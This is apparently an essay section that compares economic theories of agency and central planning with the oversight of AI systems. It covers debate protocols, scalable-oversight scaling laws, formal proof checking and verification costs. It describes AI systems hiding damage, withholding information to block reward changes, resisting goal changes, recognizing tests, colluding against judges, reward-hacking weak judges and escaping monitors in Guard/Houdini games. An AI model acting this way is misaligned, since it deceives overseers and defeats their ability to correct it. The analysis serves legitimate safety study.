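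Paul Christiano has warned that machine learning will make easily measured goals much easier to reach than hard-to-measure ones. For example, it may become easy to persuade Bob to vote for Alice but remain hard to help Bob work out whether he should. He fears that society will gradually lose control to systems that are very good at raising profits, reducing complaints and pursuing other proxies for what people want. Some of these systems might also seek influence for themselves.

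The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this does not fit what economists know about agents. They have found that agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, when results depend heavily on luck, or when they can easily coordinate. Greater intelligence has not been found to make agents harder to manage, other things being equal. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in those models are still modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would be better off with less capable ones.

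Christiano disputed that his scenario requires unusually large agency rents. He thinks ordinary rents could make AI systems rich and influential, and that these systems might later come into conflict with people. Principal–agent models measure what agents gain from a job, but not what they do with those gains afterward.

The models are also weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. They usually pair a perfectly rational agent with a principal who is just as rational and knows every action the agent could take. Very few models have a principal who reasons less well than the agent, so we can't learn much from them about what happens as that gap grows. Most models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract, and their results often change when the details do. The economist Daniel Garrett points out that it is easy to write a model in which a principal pays for a result without knowing that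 the agent can achieve it by harmful means. He thinks economists have given such cases little attention because the conclusion is so obvious, so the lack of research doesn't mean the cases can't occur.

Hanson's young ruler can illustrate Garrett's point. Suppose the ruler pays a steward a share of this year's revenue. An ordinary steward corrects the tax records, which brings in 10,000 gold coins. A cleverer one sees that selling the kingdom's seed grain would bring in 15,000 and sells it, although this will cost the kingdom 30,000 in lost harvests. The cleverer steward leaves the kingdom much worse off than the ordinary one does. But if the ruler had thought to forbid the sale, or had paid the steward out of the next ten years' revenue, the kingdom would probably have gained from hiring the cleverer one.

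So capability alone does not make an agent harder to direct, but it becomes dangerous when the principal has left out something important, because a more capable agent is more likely to find the omission. A real young ruler would also have had a council of adults who understood seed grain, whereas an overseer of an AI system may have nobody comparable to ask.

### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) argues that a principal cannot cover every circumstance, either in a contract or in the rewards used to train an AI. Nobody can think of every circumstance, and some that people do think of are too expensive to write down or too hard to verify. Sometimes it is also sensible to leave some matters undecided because the parties expect to know more later.

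They describe a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across an empty room. Later, somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A worker paid for each box would walk around the vase, even though her contract does not mention vases. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel guilty. Her contract therefore includes implied terms, which come from law, custom and other people's reactions.

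Giving the robot a list of such terms would not solve the problem, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain supplies for an emergency room, nobody will care about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and treat them as costly. OpenAI's new guidance on following social norms, which Newsroom America mentions, has a similar aim.

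This research proposal needs one safeguard. The robot would have to consider what people would think if they knew everything it had done, because a robot that tried only to avoid criticism might break the vase and hide the pieces.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on economics to suggest that when an overseer can measure only part of a job, such as the hospital's recorded overtime, a weaker incentive for that part may do less damage to the rest. They warn that a system that expects people to revise its reward might withhold information to prevent the revision, much as Soviet managers hid capacity to keep their targets low.

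Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw another lesson from a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which an agent has less reason to investigate if the principal is well enough informed to overrule the result. The principal can therefore sometimes do better by staying uninformed. For AI, this suggests a trade-off between knowing enough to step in and letting the system work well. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such lessons speculative for systems that actively resist changes to their goals, because nobody knows whether or how such systems will develop.

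### Asymmetric understanding

Brunnermeier thinks AI could create asymmetric understanding, a worse problem than hidden actions or missing terms. Under asymmetric information, one party knows facts that the other does not. For example, the seller of a used car may know that the brakes are bad when the buyer does not, but the buyer knows what bad brakes are and can hire a mechanic or ask for a guarantee. Under asymmetric understanding, neither the buyer nor the mechanic would have the ideas needed to ask the right question.

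Brunnermeier's definition of understanding is relative to a question. You understand something if a correct and more detailed account of it would not change your answer by more than an acceptable amount:

|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

Your model of a thing is good enough to answer a question if any correct model with more detail would give the same answer, within the error you can accept, for every change the question covers. By this standard, doctors understood aspirin well enough to prescribe it long before 1971, when a scientist explained how it works. The explanation did not change how they used it.

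Two parties understand each other asymmetrically if the first understands how the second will respond, but the second's best model of the first is systematically wrong. Doctors could use aspirin without knowing how it works because it always works the same way, whatever they believe about it, but an AI system might adapt to its overseers or deceive them.

Brunnermeier doubts that the usual remedies for hidden information would then work. An audit helps only if the auditor can interpret the findings. In principle, a well-designed contract can lead a human agent to reveal private information, as the Soviet bonus formula was meant to. But an AI system's explanation of a decision is another output of the same opaque process, so an overseer cannot assume it is accurate.

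Brunnermeier is inconsistent about whether this condition would be permanent or temporary, a difference that is very important for an overseer. The paper's introduction describes a decision rule that people could not interpret "even in principle", but the asymmetry over AlphaGo's move, the paper's main example, was only temporary.

### A central bank facing AI traders

Central banks would be exposed to this asymmetry because they depend on traders' responses. The traders' AI systems could learn from every speech and set of minutes a central bank has published, but the bank could not interpret the systems. It would also learn less from market prices, because it would not know how the systems had turned information into trades.

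Brunnermeier worries that traders could trap the central bank. They might take on so much debt that the bank could not raise interest rates without causing a crisis. Or they might arrange their losses so that the bank felt it had to rescue them, and realized what had happened only afterward.

He therefore favors blunt rules over finely tuned ones. Regulators have spent decades making bank rules more precise, for example by requiring different amounts of capital for different risks. Each distinction gives a cleverer opponent another place to look for a loophole. One of the results he cites is from Gabriel Carroll's work on a principal who does not know everything an agent could do.

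Suppose the principal knows of one option, in which the agent produces $100 of output at a personal cost of $9. The principal offers the agent 30% of the output. The known option would leave the agent with $30 − $9 = $21. The agent may have other options that the principal has never imagined, but will choose one only if it leaves the agent at least $21. The agent's 30% share must therefore be at least $21, so output must be at least $70, of which the principal keeps at least $49. Carroll proved that, under the model's assumptions, no more complicated contract guarantees the principal more.

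This is a good example of steering without prediction, since the principal does not know what the agent will do. But the guarantee covers only output that the principal can measure, so it would not have saved the seed grain. Blunt rules also have a drawback, because they treat good and bad risks alike. Brunnermeier admits that adopting them would be a "retreat".

His second proposal is to divide markets, with a separate venue for slow, simple orders. If AI trading failed, people could still trade there, and they would keep the skills to do so. The division would also make it more realistic to switch off AI trading in an emergency. In a single market, so much trading might depend on AI that a sudden stop would make the crisis worse. But in normal times, investors would have fewer people to trade with. Requiring human approval for large trades might not help, since a person who cannot understand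 a trade can only approve it blindly.

The third proposal concerns deliberate vagueness. Central banks often avoid saying whom they would rescue, so that nobody can rely on a rescue. Brunnermeier expects AI systems to work out any hidden rule from past behavior, and thinks only real randomness within announced limits would stay unpredictable. Suppose a bank can make a bet that gains $30 million if the central bank rescues it and loses $50 million if not. If its AI system can predict rescues, the bank will bet only when it expects one. If a lottery gives every failing bank a 50% chance of rescue, the bet loses $10 million on average, and the bank should avoid it.

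But the lottery would work only if the central bank obeyed it. Brunnermeier himself says that authorities cannot credibly promise to refuse a rescue, which is the soft budget constraint again. A central bank that would break a promise to prevent a crisis would probably also ignore a lottery result that ruled out a rescue.

Brunnermeier calls these policy ideas speculative and says that the advantages of AI probably outweigh the risks. The journalist Ann Saphir noted that the paper had few of the equations usual at Jackson Hole, and it does not estimate how likely the scenario is. In a conference reply, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Rajan asked whether the contest would really be between people and AI, since each side would have both. Regulators already deal with traders they cannot understand by requiring collateral and limiting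 debt. Rajan thought the policy changes needed more experience and debate. That seems right for markets as a whole, but Weitzman's formula suggests that the case for blunt limits is stronger wherever a single mistake could be catastrophic.

Brunnermeier also offers an alternative to blunt rules. Regulators could work with AI companies to build systems that treat their stated goals as incomplete evidence of what people want, which would give the systems a reason to accept correction. OpenAI hopes to achieve something close to this with the Model Spec. But Brunnermeier says that under asymmetric understanding, nobody can verify an AI system's goals from outside. If so, regulators could not tell whether the training had worked.

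## Can an overseer check results without redoing the work?

An overseer who cannot verify an AI system's goals may still be able to verify its work. How hard this is depends on the task. A formal proof contains everything needed to check it. With a plan for a new shop, the owner has to wait a year or two to learn whether the shop makes money. Other work offers neither kind of evidence. If an AI system advises a charity to fund one research program rather than another, nobody will see what the rejected program would have found.

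### A proof that computers checked

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its Claude model that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space. When a globe turns, for example, its axis stays where it is. The axis is an invariant subspace, a smaller flat part of the space whose points never leave it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space, and Claude found an operator that does not.

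Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Lean code is a certificate, like the prices that certify a factory's plan, so the program can confirm the result without being able to discover it.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how independent auditors rebuilt the proof from its 3,753 lines of code and ran it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. They also confirmed that a checker rejected the proof when they withheld an axiom it needs. Using several checkers helps because checkers are programs and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a bug that had undermined Lean's own checker.

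The checkers guarantee that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the intended one. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a broader family in which angles may have no meaning. If the new statement had specified a Banach space by mistake, the checkers would have accepted a correct proof of an old result. The auditors therefore traced every definition in the statement and confirmed that it describes a Hilbert space.

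Xena gives a simpler example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so somebody who copies the formula without excluding zero has written a false statement. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

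Sometimes the code does not cover the main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily assume it did.

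Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The formal statement of one theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Running the checker can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The author's computer ran out of memory checking it, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

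Even so, a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean and passed six checkers. We therefore know that the hypothesis is true, though nobody can explain why. Checking a proof doesn't show whether the result is new. Of 32 AI solutions that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers.

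Many AI-written proofs exist in two versions, one in ordinary language and one in Lean, and the two need not match. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, does not follow the written argument. Lean has therefore not confirmed the written steps, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from them. The mismatch does not undermine the theorem if the formal statement is right.

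### Profit, loss and other late results

Most tasks lack such an exact definition of success, but many have consequences that people can measure later. Suppose a bakery spends $400,000 a year on flour, wages and rent, and sells its bread for $450,000. The $50,000 profit is evidence that customers value the bread more than other businesses value the resources that went into it. Nobody has to study the recipes to find this out. If the bakery keeps losing money, it will eventually close, and other businesses can use its ovens. Mises's planner had no such check because, without prices for producer goods, the planner could not measure costs even afterwards.

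Profit is an imperfect check. Roadworks outside the door can ruin a good bakery, and a profitable one may still be wasting flour. The timing of the check also matters. A steward who sold a kingdom's seed grain would look very successful at the end of the first year, before the lack of seed reduced the next harvest.

An overseer can use results that arrive late to decide how cautious an AI system should be. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), several weaker AI overseers penalize actions that look risky, and the method adjusts caution based on observed losses. With a target of 10%, the rate of bad outcomes was 9.7% on software tasks and 10.9% in text-based games that tempt players to behave unethically. This resembles Lange's trial and error, in which the board corrected a price after seeing a shortage.

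The method works best when the overseer sees each loss soon after it happens. It also controls the average loss, which is of limited use for preventing rare disasters. If a system causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, it has a 90% chance of making its first 1,000 decisions without a disaster. An overseer would need to see about 30,000 decisions without a disaster to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000.

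### Informed oversight

An overseer who has no certificate and cannot wait for results can only judge the work itself. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people or weaker AI systems judge work they could not do or fully check unaided.

Google DeepMind describes its approach to misaligned AI as informed oversight. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say the overseer's judgment should be as good as that of a person who understood all the reasons behind the system's output and had unlimited time to reflect. Someone judging a move by AlphaGo, for example, would need to know what advantages the program had found in the move. People cannot work this out alone, so the plan is to have AI systems help, such as by training two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's answers.

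This standard depends on what the system knows. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. An overseer who understood all the agent's reasons would miss the problem too. Shah and colleagues class such cases as mistakes rather than misalignment, and would handle them with ordinary safety engineering, such as testing.

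An earlier idea, weak-to-strong generalization, relied less on checking. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models often did better than their supervisors. This result was encouraging, but an overseer cannot use it to determine whether any particular answer is right.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when the other system is looking for flaws.

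The judge does not have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that submits a large change to a computer program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent objects to a step that uses a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

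If each round of debate halves the disputed part of an argument, a dispute over a million steps narrows to a single step in 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues proved that a limited judge could settle very hard problems this way. Their proof assumes that the judge answers the last, simple question correctly and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Real debaters have limited computing power, so an honest one can lose. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that she is wrong, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. Alice divides the numbers that could be the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor is not there. Bob knows that one of these 100 claims is false, but has to guess which. He will usually pick a true one,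 and the judge will side with Alice. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has also appeared in experiments.

### Debate with a prover and an estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this trap by letting Bob say how likely each claim is, so that he does not have to find the false one:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
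2. Alice breaks the question into smaller claims, and Bob gives probabilities for those too.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a human judge.

Alice gains if she correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she gains more if his error is larger. Bob loses whatever she gains. Under the rules, Bob's probability for each claim is compared with the one implied by his probabilities for its parts before the judge gets involved.

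In the example, Bob says that the number is certainly not prime and that each range has a 1% chance of containing the factor. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 1% is too high, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. Her average gain is therefore zero, and she could profit only by knowing where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can keep Alice's average gain from false arguments close to zero using computation comparable to hers. They also proved that an honest Alice can come out ahead against any Bob. For this, she must be able to answer every smaller claim in her argument, and the argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong:

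chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if 10 of those 40 are flawed. If all 40 are equally likely to be among the flawed 10, each has a one-in-four chance of being flawed, while the conclusion certainly changes, so ρ is 4. The protocol rejects correct arguments that depend too delicately on uncertain claims, along with false arguments, because it cannot distinguish between them.

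The guarantee could be hard to use in practice. Bob's computation includes a factor of 8 for each smaller claim in a round. With two claims the factor is 64, but with ten it is about a billion, so Alice can split a question into only a few parts at a time. Her guaranteed reward also shrinks with every round. With ρ at 4 and ten rounds of splitting, it is less than one four-millionth, which might be too small to affect real training. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of its authors found and fixed.

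### Do judges do better after a debate?

The proofs assume that the human judge answers simple questions correctly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, padding or faulty logic, but neither side could invent facts. On average, the style moved judgments 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates where the style swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have less effect.

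Debate still seems to help people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Advice from a single AI, which might be defending the wrong answer, did not help. However, 57.6% is only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the experiment was designed so that about half the judges would start with a mistaken general belief.

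Debate had mixed results for AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when a critic can help an overseer check results. In the study, weaker models judged whether stronger ones had solved programming and logic problems, with a second strong model as critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. A single critique was nearly as useful as a full debate. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could check whether both conditions hold before relying on a critic.

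The format may also need to suit the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that when two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of debating, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

Training adds another difficulty because the debaters learn what persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems using a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall, because it was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic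 and training with the correct answers.

The researchers had to limit each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think such training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless somebody restricts them.

### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how often a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They set AI models against each other in four games. In each, a "Guard" tried to catch or contain a "Houdini" that tried to escape oversight. From the results they gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role, and compared it with the model's general rating on a public leaderboard. They then estimated the Guard's chance of success when the Houdini's general rating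 was 400 points higher:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. With larger gaps, success falls further in the other games and approaches 50% in debate.

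These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. More stages make each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, but must oversee one that is 500 points stronger. If each point of general ability adds one point in both roles, the Houdini leads by 300 points, and the Guard succeeds 15% of the time. With two stages, each gap is 250 points, so each Houdini leads by 50. Each stage then succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With three stages, the chance that all of them succeed falls to 16%.

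Engels and colleagues warn that the games are simple and that the models were only following instructions to deceive. Their calculation also treats the stages as independent, so the true figures could be quite different if a fault that escapes one stage is likely to escape the next. We should therefore not read 10% as a forecast for real AI systems. Still, the results show that staged oversight can fail most of the time even when each stage works nearly half the time.

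### When checking costs more than doing

If AI makes work cheap but leaves it expensive to check, checking will limit how much of the work people can safely use. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this idea with a cost of automating a task, which falls as computers improve, and a cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and on how long people must wait for feedback. They point out that the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code, whose output a person can check in seconds.

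Catalini and colleagues predict that companies will often skip the check. Suppose a piece of AI work earns a company $100 and costs $60 to verify. Two percent of the work contains errors, each of which costs other people $5,000, or $100 on average per piece. A company that doesn't pay for the damage earns $100 without checking and $40 with it. But for society, the unchecked work is worth nothing on average, and the checked work is worth $40. They therefore want developers and users to be liable for such harm. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and what it gets, and notes that organizations may forgo oversight they are able to provide.

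Human checkers may also get worse the longer they do the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one action after another stop reading what they approve. People who rarely do a task also lose the skill to judge it. Catalini and colleagues add that junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the future supply of checkers.

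Catalini and colleagues warn that when AI systems are used to check each other, the checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, three checkers together miss only one error in a thousand. But if 5% of all errors are of a kind that none of them can detect, the three together still miss about 5%, and adding more checkers with the same blind spots will not bring that below 5%.

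Catalini and colleagues do not measure how much AI systems' blind spots overlap. Carro and colleagues found that panels of up to seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than single judges, as we would expect if the judges made similar mistakes. Human panels did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence.

Proof checking is an exception to this argument. Programs checked the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof, so no person had to read them, and those programs have little in common with the model that wrote the proof. Verification will be hardest to get for work whose quality only an expert can judge.

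### Copying, rerunning and inspecting

Soviet planners could not copy a factory director to find out what he was hiding, but AI developers can run many copies of a model, give them the same task under different conditions, and compare what they do. The proof for prover–estimator debate depends on this ability to run copies. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, so that the estimator can use the prover's knowledge.

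An overseer can also test the checkers. A hospital could insert 200 known errors into old surgery schedules and count how many its AI checker finds, much as the auditors of Claude's proof withheld an axiom. This would measure the checker's miss rate, which Gosplan never had for its inspectors. But the rate would apply only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to insert.

Two copies of one model have the same blind spots, and they might cooperate against the judge instead of exposing each other. A misaligned system might also recognize a test and behave well until it is over. A Soviet director could have done the same, but would have needed other people's help to keep it up across a whole factory.

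Looking inside the model might reveal such behavior. In 2025, Shah and colleagues hoped this would eventually let overseers test whether a model's explanation matches its actual reasoning, but wrote that the research had not yet made this possible.

Even if such tools have improved since then, they are probably not yet reliable enough to be an overseer's main defense. For now, a hospital could use a monitor based on them to choose which surgery schedules a doctor should examine. If the monitor found nothing wrong with a schedule, that would be only weak evidence that the schedule was safe.

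## Would AI overseers, or many competing AIs, escape the planner's problem?

Most of the overseers discussed so far were people trying to oversee something more capable than themselves. They might do better with powerful AI systems, which could collect and process the information that earlier planners lacked. Or a society could do without a central overseer and rely on many AI systems to compete with and check one another.

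### Recording what a manager knows

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask who should own a company's assets once AI can record what local managers know. Their model has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café. No contract can cover everything, so the parties bargain over the proceeds later. A manager who owns a café gets more from the bargaining, so has more reason to learn what the neighborhood likes to eat.

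Suppose some extra effort by a manager is worth $60 when the manager and headquarters run one café together. A manager who owns the café could earn a fraction α of that without headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the $60 by λ. Under the model's bargaining rule, and leaving out a share that is the same in both cases, the effort earns the manager:

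- $10 × λ if headquarters owns both cafés
- $10 + ($30 × α) if each manager owns one

The manager has more reason to work hard under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α, which means λ above 1.6 if α is 0.2. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is sure to produce more whenever λ is above that threshold.

The model so far leaves out Hayek's objection. Suppose each café is worthless without knowledge that only its manager has. Owning the second café then gives headquarters no advantage when it works with the first manager alone, and local ownership is always better in the model. AI can weaken the objection by extracting the knowledge from sales records, transcripts and the eye movements of skilled workers. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

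Headquarters must also be able to process what it collects. If there are N similar cafés and it can handle K of them, the condition becomes:

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same α, central ownership is better only if λ exceeds about 2.4 when headquarters can handle 50 of them, but only 1.2 when it can handle all 100. AI makes central ownership more attractive by raising K, the number of cafés headquarters can handle.

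Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its stores when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But much of this happened before modern AI, and a large retailer still buys its ovens and flour at market prices, as did the city enterprises Mises discussed. The evidence suggests that computers help companies grow, but it falls far short of showing that AI could plan an economy.

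### Would the planner still have data?

The Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu went further in August 2026. In an extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he suggests that AI could make the planned economy of 20th-century socialists realistic for the first time. He expects AI to predict what people want, and what they can produce at what cost, better than prices could.

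The economist Craig Pirrong wrote a scornful reply, *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, on his blog Streetwise Professor. His best argument is that an AI planner would destroy its own source of data. It would learn about preferences and costs from records of what people bought and sold, but once it made the decisions itself, those transactions would stop. A planner that always supplied tin at $20, for example, would never find out that the canneries would switch to glass jars above $24. Its old records would also go out of date whenever a machine broke or a worker found a better way to use one.

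This is a serious problem for an AI that only reads market records. But a planner could keep markets for consumer goods, as Lange proposed, or vary the charge for tin to see who stopped using it. Pirrong himself compares American electricity markets to Lange's scheme. Power companies submit offers to sell and bids to buy for each place and period, sometimes as short as five minutes, and a central program works out which plants should run. But the program relies on offers from owners who lose money if they misjudge their costs.

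Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argued in 2023 that more computing power cannot replace such owners, because the relevant knowledge arises only when people trade what they own. Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous debunking the AI can solve the socialist calculation problem nonsense* (2026) supports this by arguing that the size of the task cannot be the obstacle, since Amazon plans for hundreds of millions of people while socialism failed in tiny Estonia. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames size, but it doesn't show that private ownership is the only remedy. Nisan and Segal's theorem leaves open the possibility that a planner could learn the right prices by asking questions, if people answered honestly.

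Acemoglu's objection in Project Syndicate would apply even to an AI that could do everything a market does. Five million Ukrainians died of famine in the early 1930s. In Acemoglu's view, Stalin had enough information to allocate grain properly, but he used it to extract as much as possible. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) mentions a famine in Maoist China that had a different cause. Provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops that people needed, and more than 30 million starved. Better information might have prevented the Chinese famine if the leaders had been willing to act on it, but it could not have prevented the Ukrainian one.

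Whoever controls a powerful AI overseer therefore needs oversight too. Acemoglu doubts that markets will keep power dispersed on their own, because a few large companies develop the leading AI models and much of humanity may end up getting its information from the same model. He favors regulation to protect decentralization, whereas Hayek is usually cited to argue against regulation.

### When the overseen have AI too

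People who argue for AI planning often overlook that firms and individuals would have AI too, not just the central planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit that machines may increase the number of situations that other machines have to consider. They call this a "red queen" scenario, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run just to stay in place.

Their formula can illustrate this if N stands for the number of operations headquarters has to follow. Suppose AI doubles K from 50 to 100, but the managers use their own AI to run twice as many operations, so N rises from 100 to 200. The ratio of N to K is still 2, and λ still has to exceed about 2.4. Recorded knowledge can also flow from headquarters to managers. A café manager who can get headquarters' purchasing expertise from a computer needs headquarters less. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the threshold in the two-café case from 1.6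 to 2.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect more centralization overall, because they think tasks are usually interdependent enough that the need for coordination outweighs these effects.

An overseer who wanted to predict every decision of 1,000 firms, each with AI as good as its own, might need as much computing power as all of them combined. It would also need their data. But an overseer who only wants to deter cheating needs far less. Suppose a firm saves $1 million by hiding its pollution and pays a $50 million fine if caught. Cheating loses money on average when:

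chance of an audit × chance the audit finds the pollution × fine > gain from cheating

If an audit finds hidden pollution 40% of the time, the overseer needs to audit just over 5% of firms. If the firms' AI gets better at hiding pollution and an audit finds it only 4% of the time, the overseer must audit more than half of them. If the rate falls below 2%, auditing every firm is not enough. Even a much more capable firm cannot predict which firms will be audited if the overseer chooses them at random, so the overseer's weakness is failing to find pollution during an audit.

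An AI overseer is therefore most likely to keep its advantage when the firm has to supply a certificate, or when the overseer has evidence the firm cannot alter, such as readings from the overseer's own sensors in a river. It loses much of that advantage when the firm writes the records. If the overseer runs the same model as the firm, it may be better able to anticipate what the firm's system will do, but the two will share blind spots.

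Farrell and Shalizi expect this contest to arise inside governments. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and officials have learned to manipulate them. If the leaders turn to AI-written reports, officials can have their staff write documents for the AI to read. Farrell and Shalizi do not predict which side will gain. They also cite research showing that authoritarian states suppress the open dissent from which a model could learn to predict unrest, a problem that Pirrong's planner shares.

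### The case for many overseers

If a single overseer would have these difficulties, it may be better not to rely on one. In *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (City Journal, 2026), Thierer compares governments that try to ensure AI alignment with planners who treated society as a math problem. He asks whose values an aligned system would follow, and who would have the authority to impose them. He opposes moratoria on AI development, licensing and government "kill switches". Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) also warns that precautionary laws presume new technology is harmful until proven safe, and so prevent people from learning by trial and error.

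Some AI companies use Hayek in the same way. Thinking Machines, for example, argued that a centralized intelligence would face the planner's problem because people's most useful knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting (quoted in DBx 2026, on the blog Cafe Hayek).

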